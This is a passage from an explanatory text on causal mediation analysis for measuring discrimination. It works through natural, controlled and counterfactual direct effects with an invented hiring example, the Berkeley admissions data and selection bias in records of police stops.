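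The marked line then drops the condition M(x0) = m from the average. We now need only how everyone from the region would fare under x1 with credential status m, rather than how people with a certain credential status under x0 would fare under x1, which no data show. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, describe cross-world independence as what lets an analyst combine results from two experiments. One randomises both X and M to find the average of Y(x1, m), and the other randomises X alone to find how often M(x0) equals m.

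The next line uses the condition on X and M to replace the unknown distribution of M(x0) with the credential rates of actual members of x0. The final line replaces the average of Y(x1, m) with hiring rates from the company's files, using the same steps as for the controlled effect.

E[Y(x0)] has the same form with x0 in place of x1. Subtracting it and averaging over regions gives the mediation formula for the natural direct effect:

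NDE = Σ_z Σ_m (E[Y | x1, m, z] − E[Y | x0, m, z]) P(m | x0, z) P(z)

In the hiring example, the natural direct effect is 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.08 in region Z = 0 and 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.24 in region Z = 1. Applicants without the credential add nothing to either effect. The average over the two regions is −0.16.

The differences in brackets also appear in the adjustment formula for the controlled effect. When all the conditions hold, the natural effect is therefore an average of controlled effects, weighted by how common each mediator value is in group x0. If cross-world independence fails, the formula can still be calculated, but the result may not be the natural direct effect.

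### An exact split of the total effect

The natural direct effect has a matching natural indirect effect:

NIE = E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x1, M(x0))]

The indirect effect keeps everyone in x1 and changes only their credentials, from those they would have had under x0 to those they would have under x1. In the hiring example, this is 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08. Adding the direct and indirect effects cancels the nested term and leaves E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x0)], the total effect of −0.24. Two-thirds of the total effect is therefore direct and one-third indirect. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that the sum is exact even when X and M interact or the relationships are nonlinear.

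The split also works in the earlier case that the controlled effect could not handle, where religion had no influence on the credential. M(x0) and M(x1) are then the same for everyone, so the indirect effect is zero and the direct effect equals the total effect.

The controlled direct effect has no matching indirect effect. Fixing the credential blocks the path through it, but no variable lies on the direct arrow from religion to the decision, so fixing variables can't block that arrow and leave only the indirect path. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that E[Y(x, 1) − Y(x, 0)], the effect of the credential with religion fixed, is not an indirect effect, since it measures how the credential affects the decision but not whether religion affects who has the credential.

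When the mediator has two values, the natural indirect effect at each value of Z is the effect of X on M multiplied by the effect of M on Y under x1. Belonging to x1 lowers the chance of holding the credential by 0.4, and the credential raises an x1 applicant's chance of being hired by 0.2 on average, so the indirect effect is −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08. This figure partly depends on the company's own discrimination, because the credential would raise the same applicants' chance of being hired by 0.4 if the company treated them as members of x0. If the company ignored credentials held by x1 applicants, the indirect effect would be zero, however large the gap in credentials. A small indirect effect is therefore weak evidence that unequal access to the credential does little harm.

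Pearl's original definition of the indirect effect instead keeps everyone in x0 and gives them the credentials they would have had under x1: E[Y(x0, M(x1))] − E[Y(x0)]. In his hiring illustration, this is the change in men's hiring if training gave men the same distribution of qualifications as women. For the invented company, it is 0.36 − 0.52 = −0.16. Adding this to the natural direct effect gives −0.32, which overshoots the total effect. In Pearl's theorem, the total effect is the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from x1 to x0, which is +0.08. Both versions are called the "natural indirect effect", so a reader needs to check which one a study reports. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), which studies race and AI-driven credit decisions, uses the version that can be added to the natural direct effect to give the total effect.

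### Why the reference group matters

Instead of giving everyone the credentials they would have had under x0, we could give them those they would have had under x1. The direct effect is then

E[Y(x1)] − E[Y(x0, M(x1))] = 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08

This direct effect is half the earlier figure for the same company and applicants. The matching indirect effect is Pearl's −0.16, so the total is still −0.24, but one-third of it is now direct and two-thirds indirect. Steen and Vansteelandt give Robins and Greenland's older names for the two direct effects. The *pure* direct effect uses mediators under x0, and the *total* direct effect uses mediators under x1. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, note that the two splits agree when X and M do not interact but generally differ otherwise.

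To see where the difference comes from, suppose that everyone who would hold the credential as a member of x1 would also hold it as a member of x0. With the threshold rule for hiring, 24% of applicants would get the job as members of x0 but not as members of x1. They fall into three equal groups:

- 8% would have the credential either way and lose the job only because the company penalises their religion.
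- 8% would lose the job only because they would not have the credential.
- 8% would lose the credential, but the company's penalty would have cost them the job even if they had kept it.

For the last group, which includes the applicant at the start of this section, either change would be enough by itself to cause the loss. Their loss counts as direct if the mediators are held at their values under x0, and as indirect if they are held at their values under x1.

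In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the research question should determine the choice of split. They recommend using mediator values under x0 when researchers take a direct effect for granted and want to know whether there is also an indirect one, and values under x1 when they want to know whether there is a direct effect in addition to the indirect one. If neither question has priority, they suggest reporting both splits.

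A discrimination inquiry usually allows that differences in qualifications may explain the gap and looks for something beyond them. By this reasoning, it should use mediators under x1, although *Decomposing Discrimination* and Pearl's definition use mediators under the reference value. In practical terms, the −0.08 also means that if everyone belonged to x1, with the credentials that go with it, and the company began treating them as members of x0, its hiring rate would rise from 28% to 36%.

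Pearl supports his definition with a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court. The court held that the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or religion and "everything else had been the same". Pearl calls the natural direct effect a literal translation of this test. The translation is literal for someone who belongs to x0, but the person who sues is more likely to belong to x1, and for them "everything else" is the record they built as a member of x1.

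The choice can hide discrimination completely. Suppose everyone would hold the credential as a member of x0, but only 40% would as a member of x1. The company hires 60% of credentialed applicants from either group. It would hire 20% of uncredentialed applicants if they belonged to x0, but it hires none from x1. The natural direct effect with mediators under x0 is zero, because everyone would then have the credential. With mediators under x1, it is 0.6 × (−0.20) = −0.12. An analyst can't estimate this second figure from the company's records, because they contain no uncredentialed members of x0.

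### When the natural and controlled effects coincide

If, for each person, changing X alters the outcome by the same amount at every value of M, the controlled effect is the same for every m, and both versions of the natural effect equal it. This follows from the definitions and does not require cross-world independence.

According to *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects*, the natural and controlled direct effects are equal under cross-world independence even if only the average effect, CDE(m), is constant across m. When there are confounders Z, CDE(m) must be constant across m at each value of Z. The overall average can be constant because differences at some values of Z cancel differences at others, and the natural effect may weight those values differently.

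Linear models without interactions are the standard case. Code x0 as 0 and x1 as 1, and suppose that

E[Y | X, M, Z] = θ0 + θ1X + θ2M + θ4Z

If the identification conditions hold, θ1 is both the controlled and the natural direct effect, and the natural indirect effect is θ2 multiplied by the effect of X on M. This is why the older practice of taking a regression coefficient as the direct effect worked in such models.

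Adding an interaction term, θ3XM, makes the controlled and natural effects differ. The controlled effect becomes θ1 + θ3m, and the natural effect becomes θ1 + θ3E[M(x0)]. In the hiring example, after averaging over region, θ1 = 0 and θ3 = −0.20. The average of M(x0) is 0.8, so the natural effect is −0.16. Replacing that average with the average of M(x1), 0.4, gives −0.08.

The controlled and natural direct effects can still differ when a logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no decisions, has no interaction term. In such a model, belonging to x1 multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every mediator value. If it halves the odds, a 60% chance of being hired with the credential falls to about 43%, a loss of 17 percentage points, while a 20% chance without it falls to about 11%, a loss of 9 points. X and M therefore interact on the scale of hiring rates, so the controlled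 effect varies with m, and the natural effect depends on the share of the reference group that holds the credential.

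## The counterfactual direct effect

The counterfactual direct effect is the natural direct effect averaged only over people who actually belong to a given group, x:

Ctf-DE(x) = E[Y(x1, M(x0)) | X = x] − E[Y(x0) | X = x]

The counterfactual direct effect compares the same two potential outcomes as the natural direct effect, but averages them only over individuals with X = x. Zhang and Bareinboim introduced the effect. Plečko and Bareinboim later renamed it the x-specific direct effect, because the natural effect is a counterfactual quantity too.

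For members of x0 in the hiring example, the term E[Y(x0) | X = x0] is the rate at which the company hires them, 52%. If the company treated these people as members of x1 but their credentials stayed the same, it would hire 46% of those with the credential, since most of them come from region Z = 0, and 20% of the others. The overall rate would be 0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.408, so the counterfactual direct effect for x0 is 0.408 − 0.52 = −0.112.

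For members of x1, both terms of the counterfactual direct effect are hypothetical. If they had the credentials they would have had under x0, the company would hire 0.8 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 31.2% of them as members of x1 and 52% as members of x0. The effect for this group is 0.312 − 0.52 = −0.208.

### Why actual membership matters

Each group's effect is an average of the same two regional effects, weighted by the share of the group born in each region. The effect is almost twice as large for x1 because the company penalises x1 more heavily among applicants born in region Z = 1, who make up 80% of x1 but only 20% of x0.

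| | Region Z = 0 | Region Z = 1 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural direct effect within the region | −0.08 | −0.24 | |
| Regional mix of x0 | 80% | 20% | −0.112 |
| Regional mix of x1 | 20% | 80% | −0.208 |
| Regional mix of all applicants | 50% | 50% | −0.160 |

The natural direct effect is therefore an average of the two counterfactual direct effects, weighted by the size of each group:

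NDE = Ctf-DE(x0) P(x0) + Ctf-DE(x1) P(x1)

If the groups are equal in size, the natural direct effect is 0.5 × (−0.112) + 0.5 × (−0.208) = −0.16. It therefore depends on the relative size of the groups, as CDE(1) does. Changing the relative size of the groups leaves the two counterfactual effects unchanged, provided the regional mix within each group stays the same.

Averaging over everyone can also hide discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half of all applicants are young, so the natural direct effect is zero. But about 59% of the women are young, so the hiring rate for women would rise by 3.6 points if the company treated them as men. By symmetry, the rate for men would also rise by 3.6 points if it treated them as women.

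The same cancellation can happen within a group. If exactly half of the women were young, their counterfactual direct effect would also be zero, and an analyst would find the discrimination only by looking at each age group separately. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, under the standard fairness model, zero effects at every value of the confounders imply a zero effect in each group, which implies a zero natural effect, though neither implication holds in reverse.

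Conditioning on membership makes no difference if the confounders have the same distribution in both groups, or if the natural direct effect is the same at every value of the confounders. A linear model without interactions meets the second condition.

### Computing it from records

Under the standard fairness model, Zhang and Bareinboim derive this formula:

Ctf-DE(x) = Σ_z Σ_m (E[Y | x1, m, z] − E[Y | x0, m, z]) P(m | x0, z) P(z | x)

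The derivation begins with people in group x who come from region z. In the standard model, once we know someone's region, knowing their actual group gives no further information about Y(x1, m) or M(x0). The natural direct effect within a region is therefore the same for both groups, and the analyst can compute it with the mediation formula, which relies on cross-world independence. The analyst then averages these effects over the regions that members of x come from.

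The formula differs from the one for the natural direct effect only in using P(z | x) instead of P(z). The credential rates, P(m | x0, z), stay the same even for members of x1, because the definition assigns them the credentials they would have had under x0.

The change in weights can make the effect computable for one group when it is not computable for the whole population. Suppose some applicants came from a third region where everybody belongs to x1. The records would contain no x0 applicants from that region to compare them with, so the analyst could not compute the natural effect or the counterfactual effect for x1. The counterfactual effect for x0 would be unaffected, because the third region would have zero weight in it.

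### Splitting the whole gap

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of −0.24, but the raw gap in hiring is −0.264. To account for the rest, Zhang and Bareinboim defined an indirect and a spurious effect to go with the direct one. Their formulas also use changes in the reverse direction, from x1 to x0. It helps to write Ctf-DE(x) as DE(x0→x1 | x), where the arrow runs from the baseline value to the new one. The other two effects are

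IE(x0→x1 | x) = E[Y(x0, M(x1)) | x] − E[Y(x0) | x]

SE(x0→x1) = E[Y(x0) | x1] − E[Y(x0) | x0]

The indirect effect is Pearl's version restricted to one group. The spurious effect compares the outcomes the two groups would have had if everyone had belonged to x0. Religion is then the same for everyone, so any remaining difference comes from the confounders. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) gives an example: if rates of ADHD diagnosis vary with family income and social status, which also affect results in science and mathematics, pupils with and without a diagnosis would have different results even if they were treated identically.

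Zhang and Bareinboim's causal explanation formula combines the three effects. One version uses the direct and indirect effects for members of x0:

Raw gap = DE(x0→x1 | x0) − IE(x1→x0 | x0) − SE(x1→x0)

The minus signs appear because the indirect and spurious effects here measure the change from x1 to x0. To see why the formula is exact, we can turn the hiring rate of x0 into that of x1 in three steps.

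| | Hiring rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Members of x0 as they are | 52.0% | |
| The company treats them as members of x1 | 40.8% | −0.112 (direct) |
| They also have the credentials they would have had under x1 | 30.4% | −0.104 (indirect) |
| Members of x1, with their own regional mix, take their place | 25.6% | −0.048 (spurious) |

Each step begins where the previous one ended, so the changes must add up to the raw gap of −0.264. Changes defined this way add up to the raw gap for any structural equations.

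The other version uses the direct and indirect effects for members of x1:

Raw gap = SE(x0→x1) + IE(x0→x1 | x1) − DE(x1→x0 | x1)

This decomposition first switches from members of x0 to members of x1. If members of x1 had belonged to x0, the company would have hired 52% of them, the same rate as for actual members of x0, so the spurious part is zero. If they had the credentials they actually hold but the company still treated them as members of x0, it would hire 36% of them, so the indirect part is −0.16. The company actually treats them as members of x1 and hires 25.6% of them, so the direct part is −0.104.

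The spurious part is −0.048 in one version and zero in the other because the company takes region into account only for members of x1. The label "spurious" could therefore mislead a court, because the company is responsible for those 4.8 points, which would disappear if it treated x1 applicants as it treats x0 applicants. Zhang and Bareinboim count some spurious effects as discrimination, such as redlining, where a bank refuses to serve certain neighbourhoods and so excludes the racial groups that live there.

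In linear models without interactions, the order of the steps makes no difference. The minus signs also disappear, so the raw gap is the sum of the direct, indirect and spurious effects of changing x0 to x1.

### How much of the gap is direct

The direct part is 42% of the gap in the version for x0 and 39% in the version for x1. These shares are close, but taking the same three steps in other orders gives very different shares. The size of the direct step depends on whose treatment changes and which credentials they have at that point.

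| Direct effect of belonging to x1 | With credentials under x0 | With credentials under x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of x0 | −0.112 | −0.056 |
| Members of x1 | −0.208 | −0.104 |
| All applicants | −0.160 | −0.080 |

Each of the four figures for a single group is the direct part of an exact split of the raw gap. For example, −0.208 goes with a spurious part of zero and an indirect part of −0.056. An analyst could therefore attribute anything from 21% to 79% of the gap to direct discrimination without making an arithmetic error. Reporting the percentage of a gap that is direct means little unless the analyst also specifies the group and the credentials.

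Both versions of the causal explanation formula measure the direct effect with people's actual credentials left unchanged, so the two figures have a practical meaning. If the company began treating x1 applicants as it treats x0 applicants, the gap would shrink by 0.104, to −0.16. If it instead treated x0 applicants as badly as it treats x1 applicants, the gap would shrink by 0.112, to −0.152. A court considering a remedy for the people who were turned down would presumably be more interested in the 0.104.

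Using actual credentials also makes the direct effect easier to compute. Vansteelandt and VanderWeele, in *Natural direct and indirect effects on the exposed*, show that the necessary assumptions are only slightly stronger than those for the controlled direct effect. In particular, they allow unmeasured confounding of X and M. In the earlier case, members of x1 tend to grow up far from an exam centre, and only 60% would have obtained the credential even as members of x0. An analyst without data on distance would still get the correct direct effects of −0.112 for x0 and −0.104 for x1. But for members of x1 with the credentials they would have had as members of x0, the analyst would calculate −0.208, when the true figure is about −0.156. The analyst would also divide the rest of the gap incorrectly into indirect and spurious parts, attributing to religion a difference in credentials that is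 partly due to distance.

The assumptions are stronger than those for the controlled effect in one respect. Among members of x1 from the same region, people with and without the credential must have the same average prospects if they were treated as members of x0 with a given credential status. This is still a form of cross-world independence. Vansteelandt and VanderWeele also allow for intermediate confounders, but the analyst must then specify how much the mediator's effect on the outcome differs between the groups among otherwise similar people. The data cannot show this difference.

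The two figures also arise in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard method for studying wage gaps. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) describes how it divides a gap into a part explained by differences in the groups' characteristics and an unexplained remainder. If an economist took the credential and region as the characteristics and compared the religious groups at each combination of the two, the unexplained part would be −0.112 with the characteristics of x0 as weights and −0.104 with those of x1. Under the assumptions above, the unexplained part is therefore a direct effect. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows with real and simulated data that the choice of reference group in this decomposition can reverse an analysis's conclusion.

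### The religious hiring simulation

Zhang and Bareinboim tested their measures on a simulation of their religious hiring example, in which the company looks only at education. Half the simulated population are non-believers with higher education, and the rest are believers without it. The company hires every non-believer and no believers, so the raw gap is −1. From 5,000 simulated records, Zhang and Bareinboim report a spurious effect of −1 and counterfactual direct and indirect effects of zero.

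These results are correct for the simulated company, but only because Zhang and Bareinboim wrote its equations and so knew how it made decisions. A company that ignored education and rejected every believer would produce the same records, but its direct effect would be −1. The identification formula cannot distinguish the two companies because it requires the hiring rate of educated believers, and there are none. A real court would need records of some applicants whose religion and education did not go together in this way.

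In another simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim used the explanation formula to choose between policies. The attribute, mediator and confounder all influenced a yes-or-no decision through a logistic model, and the raw gap was 0.352. They calculated that removing the direct path would leave a gap of 0.277, removing the indirect path 0.306, and removing the spurious path 0.121. Each forecast subtracts the relevant part from the total gap, so it is correct only if the reform matches the change that defines that part. In the hiring example, subtracting the direct part for x1 correctly predicts what would happen if the company treated x1 applicants as it treats x0 applicants. It would not predict the effect of a different reform, such as ignoring the credential.

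They also suggest a use in affirmative action, which US courts have required to be "narrowly tailored". On their definition, a preference for the disadvantaged group meets this standard if it offsets no more than the disparity that remains once direct discrimination has ended. For the invented company, equal treatment would raise the hiring rate of x1 to 36%, compared with 52% for x0. A preference could then raise the x1 rate by up to another 16 points. This definition sets a numerical limit on the preference but does not settle whether the remaining disparity justifies one.

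### When confounders are hidden

The identification formula assumes that the analyst has measured every confounder. Zhang and Bareinboim also consider an extended model in which unmeasured variables may link the attribute, confounders, mediators and decision. To find the direct effect for members of x0, the analyst needs their average nested outcome, which we can write as

E[Y(x1, M(x0)) | x0] = Σ_m E[Y(x1, m) | x0, m] P(m | x0)

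This equation holds whatever the hidden confounders are, because the credential status that members of x0 would have under x0 is the one they actually have. The records contain P(m | x0), the share of the group with each credential status. The difficult term is E[Y(x1, m) | x0, m], the average outcome for members of x0 with credential status m if the company treated them as members of x1.

An experiment on invented applications does not provide this term, because the credentials on the forms do not come from real people's histories. Zhang and Bareinboim propose experiments that record each person's natural group and mediator before changing the group. To compute the spurious and indirect effects, the analyst also needs the average outcome that members of one group would have if they had belonged to the other from the start, E[Y(x) | x′]. For religion, estimating this by experiment would mean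 changing people's upbringing, which is far harder than changing an entry on a form.

Zhang and Bareinboim's simulation of the extended model shows that a small raw gap can hide a large direct effect. Members of both groups receive a favourable decision about 90% of the time. Changing the attribute reverses the decision, but it also changes the mediator, which reverses the decision back. They estimate a direct effect of −0.81, but the indirect path almost exactly offsets it, so the raw gap is only 0.009.

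*FairCauseSyn* (2025) reports a smaller case of this kind in real health data, with a raw gap of about −1.2 percentage points and a direct effect of −4.8 points against male patients. With the minus signs in the explanation formula applied, the indirect path contributes +4.7 points and the spurious path −1.2. The spurious estimate has a margin of more than 5 points either way, so the data provide little information about confounding, but the direct estimate is much more precise.

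Analysts can sometimes avoid a special experiment by combining records with the results of ordinary experiments. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) provides an algorithm that takes a causal graph, including any hidden confounders, and a list of the available data. It either returns a formula for a nested counterfactual or shows that the graph and data do not determine its value. If they do not, an analyst may still be able to calculate a range for it. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) separates the terms that the data determine from those that hidden confounders could alter, then bounds the second group. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* also computes bounds and applies them to scores that predict reoffending.

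## Assumptions that all three effects need

The controlled direct effect requires fewer assumptions than the natural and counterfactual effects, but an analyst still can't confirm all of them from a company's records. The assumption that nothing unrecorded influences both the mediator and the decision is perhaps the hardest to defend.

### A hidden cause of the mediator and the decision

In an earlier variation on the hiring example, without regions, unrecorded motivation hid a real direct effect. It can also create a false one. As before, half of each group is highly motivated. No unmotivated members of x1 hold the credential, while 80% of people in every other subgroup do. This time, the company ignores religion. Among applicants with the credential, it hires 70% of the motivated and 50% of the others. Among those without it, the rates are 30% and 10%.

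The causal graph has the path X → M ← H → Y, where H is motivation, plus an arrow from M to Y. There is no arrow from X to Y, so religion has no direct effect. Religion and motivation are unrelated in the applicant pool as a whole. But the credential is a collider, a variable with arrows into it from two causes, and comparing people who share a value of a collider makes its causes look related. Religion and motivation look related among applicants with the credential because members of x1 needed motivation to get it and members of x0 did not.

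| | Group x0 | Group x1 | Apparent direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated, among credential holders | 50% | 100% | |
| Hiring rate with the credential | 60% | 70% | +0.10 |
| Motivated, among people without it | 50% | 17% | |
| Hiring rate without the credential | 20% | 13% | −0.07 |

An analyst would wrongly conclude both that the company favours x1 among credential holders and that it penalises x1 among everyone else. The mediation formula for the natural effect averages the same two differences, giving 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.067) = +0.067. Because this variation has no regions, the formula for the counterfactual effect also gives +0.067. More records of the same kind would not help, because a company that did treat the groups this way, with no hidden cause, would produce identical records.

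### The Berkeley admissions data re-examined

In 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. (The 14-point gap used earlier covers only the six largest departments.) The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues found in 1975 that men's and women's admission rates did not differ significantly within departments, and concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. Another statistician, William Kruskal, objected that this comparison could mislead if something unrecorded, such as the applicant's state of residence, influenced both the choice of department and the admission decision. Fairness researchers have used the Berkeley example many times since, mostly without addressing Kruskal's objection. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) tests for a direct effect of sex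 while allowing for such a hidden cause.

Suppose that sex has no direct effect on admission. Each applicant then has a fixed result at department m, which would either admit or reject them whatever their sex. If men and women do not differ in the hidden characteristics that matter, the share of women whom the department would admit and the share of men whom it would reject must add up to exactly 1. The women who actually applied there and got in are only some of the women it would admit, and the men who applied and failed are only some of the men it would reject. With x1 for women, x0 for men and M for department, this means that

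P(M = m, Y = 1 | x1) + P(M = m, Y = 0 | x0) ≤ 1

The same must hold with men and women swapped. These conditions are called instrumental-variable inequalities, which Pearl published in 1995. If the data violated one of them for any department, sex must have a direct effect on admission. This conclusion assumes that sex shares no hidden cause with department choice or admission, and that the process that brought applicants into the dataset did not distort it.

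Bhadane and colleagues calculated which underlying probabilities were plausible given the records of Berkeley's six largest departments, drew a million sets of them and found none that violated the inequalities. They prove that whenever the inequalities hold, some model without a direct effect fits the data perfectly, but models with a direct effect can fit equally well. They therefore conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data.

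The data could hardly have failed the test, because none of the six departments attracted more than a third of the men or a third of the women, so the two shares in the inequality could never add up to more than two-thirds. A department could have admitted every man and rejected every woman and still passed, because in principle all the women who applied there might have been weak candidates. For any department, the possible values of CDE(m) therefore cover a range at least 1.3 wide, out of a maximum of 2 (from −1 to 1). For a mediator with two values, Bhadane and colleagues show that requiring the natural direct effect to be zero gives an even weaker test, since favouritism in one department can cancel the opposite favouritism in another.

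The same conclusion holds for 5,239 PhD students at a large Dutch university, which awarded a distinction to 6.6% of the men and 3.7% of the women. Unlike at Berkeley, the gap remains within academic fields. An analyst who assumes there is no hidden cause would therefore conclude that sex had a direct effect, but could not tell whether it did after allowing for one.

Equal rates would not rule out bias even without a hidden cause, because opposite biases can cancel out, as they could between regions in the hiring example. If a department assigned applicants at random to two assessors, one who admitted all the men and no women and one who did the opposite, it would admit about half of each sex.

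### Comparable people in both groups

Positivity requires comparable people in both groups. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with prosecutors deciding whether to charge people the police have arrested. Every case needs a "twin" that matches it in everything except the arrested person's race. If police arrested only Black people for some offence, those cases would have no twins.

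An analyst can check positivity, unlike the absence of a hidden cause. For each case in their data, Gaebler and colleagues estimated the probability that the arrested person was Black, given the other recorded details. Very few of the estimates were close to 0 or 1, so most cases could be matched. An analyst can drop cases that have no match, but the result then applies only to the cases that remain. The dropped cases may be the more troubling ones, since an offence for which police arrest only Black people is an obvious place to look for discrimination.

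Even when every combination occurs, some may be rare. If the company in the original hiring example had 1,000 applicants, only 40 would be credentialed members of x1 born in region Z = 0. Half of all applicants come from that region, so CDE(1) gives it half the weight. The estimate of −0.20 would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, and those 40 people would account for more than half of its variance.

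Recording more about each applicant makes a hidden cause less likely, but it also makes positivity harder to satisfy. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and the analyst needs members of both groups in each one that the formula uses. Most analysts use regression to fill in the empty combinations, which assumes that they follow the same pattern as the others. The analyst can't check that assumption from the records.

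### What it means to change race or sex

The notation Y(x1, m) makes sense only if there is a definite answer to what would happen if an applicant's group changed and their credential did not. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland argued that an attribute could not be a cause in this sense, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit of study.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes a different objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can change the signs of race in this way, but objects that the counterfactual definition of discrimination compares people who are identical except for race. Most academics and judges say they regard racial categories as products of history, including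 slavery, segregated housing and schooling, and unequal access to jobs, rather than of biology. If that is right, race partly determines what someone's other characteristics mean. Changing only skin colour or a name then changes only a sign of race, but if an analyst changes everything that race involves, the two people being compared are no longer otherwise identical. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) extends the criticism to methods that separate direct from mediated effects, because they also change race in a causal diagram and trace the consequences along its arrows.

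The usual reply is that the cause is the attribute as the decision-maker perceives it, which an experimenter can change. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs under different names, some common among Black Americans and others among White Americans. Gaebler and colleagues similarly imagine replacing "white" with "Black" in the police report a prosecutor reads. Changing the perception does not affect the applicant's schooling or the suspect's conduct, because both are already in the past.

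This reply gives a clear meaning to Y(x, m), and so to the controlled effect. The natural effect also needs M(x0) for a member of x1, and the reply does not give that a clear meaning, because a recruiter's perception cannot change a person's past education. The two direct effects that use people's actual credentials, −0.112 for x0 and −0.104 for x1 in the original hiring example, avoid this difficulty.

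*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which "Black names" also led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal record. If such beliefs are part of perceiving someone's race, an analyst who adjusts for social class removes part of the effect they set out to measure. If they do so deliberately, because only some of these beliefs seem wrong to act on, they are making the choice based on a view about fairness, not on statistics.

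Matching two files also doesn't make them equivalent. In one of their examples, a prosecutor reads about a Black person and a white person who were both arrested in Brownsville, a mostly Black, low-income part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location surprising only for the white person. The credential in the hiring example could work the same way. A recruiter who knows that 80% of x0 but only 40% of x1 hold it might see it as a sign of unusual determination in an x1 applicant. If the company hired 60% of credential holders in each group, CDE(1) would be zero, but whether that was equal treatment would depend on whether the company should give x1 applicants credit for the harder route.

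Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state what they think a perception of race includes and which differences between people justify treating them differently. They do not conclude that testing for discrimination is impossible. Their objection does not change the count in a CV experiment, because the number of offers that change with the name is a fact about employers. The objection is harder to set aside in work with records, where the analyst's choice of what to hold fixed determines which effect the formula gives.

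*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists another response, which is to treat race as a cluster of components and change those instead. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, change the whole cluster at once. They imagine replacing the civilian in a police encounter with one of another race, who has a different skin tone and perhaps different speech and clothing. This avoids having to separate race from its signs, but the resulting effect may include an officer's reaction to the civilian's clothing. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) cites recent work on both sides of the debate.

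### Who appears in the records

Police records cover only the people whom officers stopped. If race affects who gets stopped, the records can mislead in the same way as the comparison of credential holders. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) draws the graph as Race → Selected ← H → Drugs, where H is anything unrecorded that affects both whom police stop and who carries drugs. In this graph, race and drug possession are unrelated in the population but associated among the people whom police stop. The records alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which race and drug possession really are related and police stop people at random.

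Knox and colleagues examine how this affects studies of police use of force. In a hypothetical city, officers have 1,000 encounters with white civilians and 1,000 with minority civilians, in identical circumstances. They stop everyone involved in a serious incident, but in minor incidents they stop only minority civilians. In either kind of stop, they are 10 percentage points more likely to use force against a minority civilian than a white one.

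| Per 1,000 encounters | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in serious incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 40 | 50 |
| Stops in minor incidents | 0 | 200 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 0 | 40 |
| Force per recorded stop | 40% | 30% |

Here Y = 1 means that an officer used force, so a positive effect is a harm to minority civilians. The controlled direct effect among recorded stops is +0.10. With the stop going ahead either way, officers would use force 10 percentage points more often if the civilian belonged to the minority than if the civilian were white. But the difference in the records is −0.10, because the white civilians in the data were all involved in serious incidents. This makes the police appear gentler with minority civilians.

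An analysis of recorded stops alone can give the right answer if officers would use force as often in stops they make regardless of race as in stops they make only because of race. Knox and colleagues consider this condition highly implausible, since an officer's suspicion and sense of threat can lead to both a stop and force, and reports rarely capture them well.

They therefore estimate a different quantity, the whole effect of race on the minority civilians whom police stopped, including the effect on whether the stop happened. If ρ is the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a white civilian, this effect is the recorded difference plus ρ times the rate of force in white stops. In the invented city, ρ is two-thirds, so the effect is −0.10 + (2/3) × 0.40 = +0.17. The formula has assumptions of its own:

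- Every use of force appears in the records.
- Police never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
- Force is at least as common in stops that would happen regardless of race as in those that happen only because of it.
- Encounters with the two groups are alike once the analyst has adjusted for the recorded circumstances.

The records give almost no information about ρ, so Knox and colleagues took values of about a third from a separate analysis. They applied the method to roughly 5 million New York pedestrian stops from 2003 to 2013. The conventional comparison suggested that police had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of their race, while the estimate from their method was about 56,000. The estimated share of uses of force against these groups that were discriminatory rose from 10% to 39%. A 2026 *Corrigendum* by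 Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reports that a coding error had given ρ the wrong value in some estimates for Black civilians (0.35 instead of 0.32). Fixing the error changed those estimates slightly but did not change any of the conclusions.

Information from outside the records can reduce the dependence on ρ. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing (2020)* uses Bayes' formula to compare the risk of force per encounter without estimating how often encounters lead to stops. The only outside information this requires is the racial mix of encounters. In the invented city, the ratio of minority to white rates of force per stop is 0.75. Minority civilians account for three times as many stops as white civilians but the same number of encounters, so the ratio per encounter is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing (2024)* also studies New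 York, using new estimands that allow for some kinds of unmeasured confounding.

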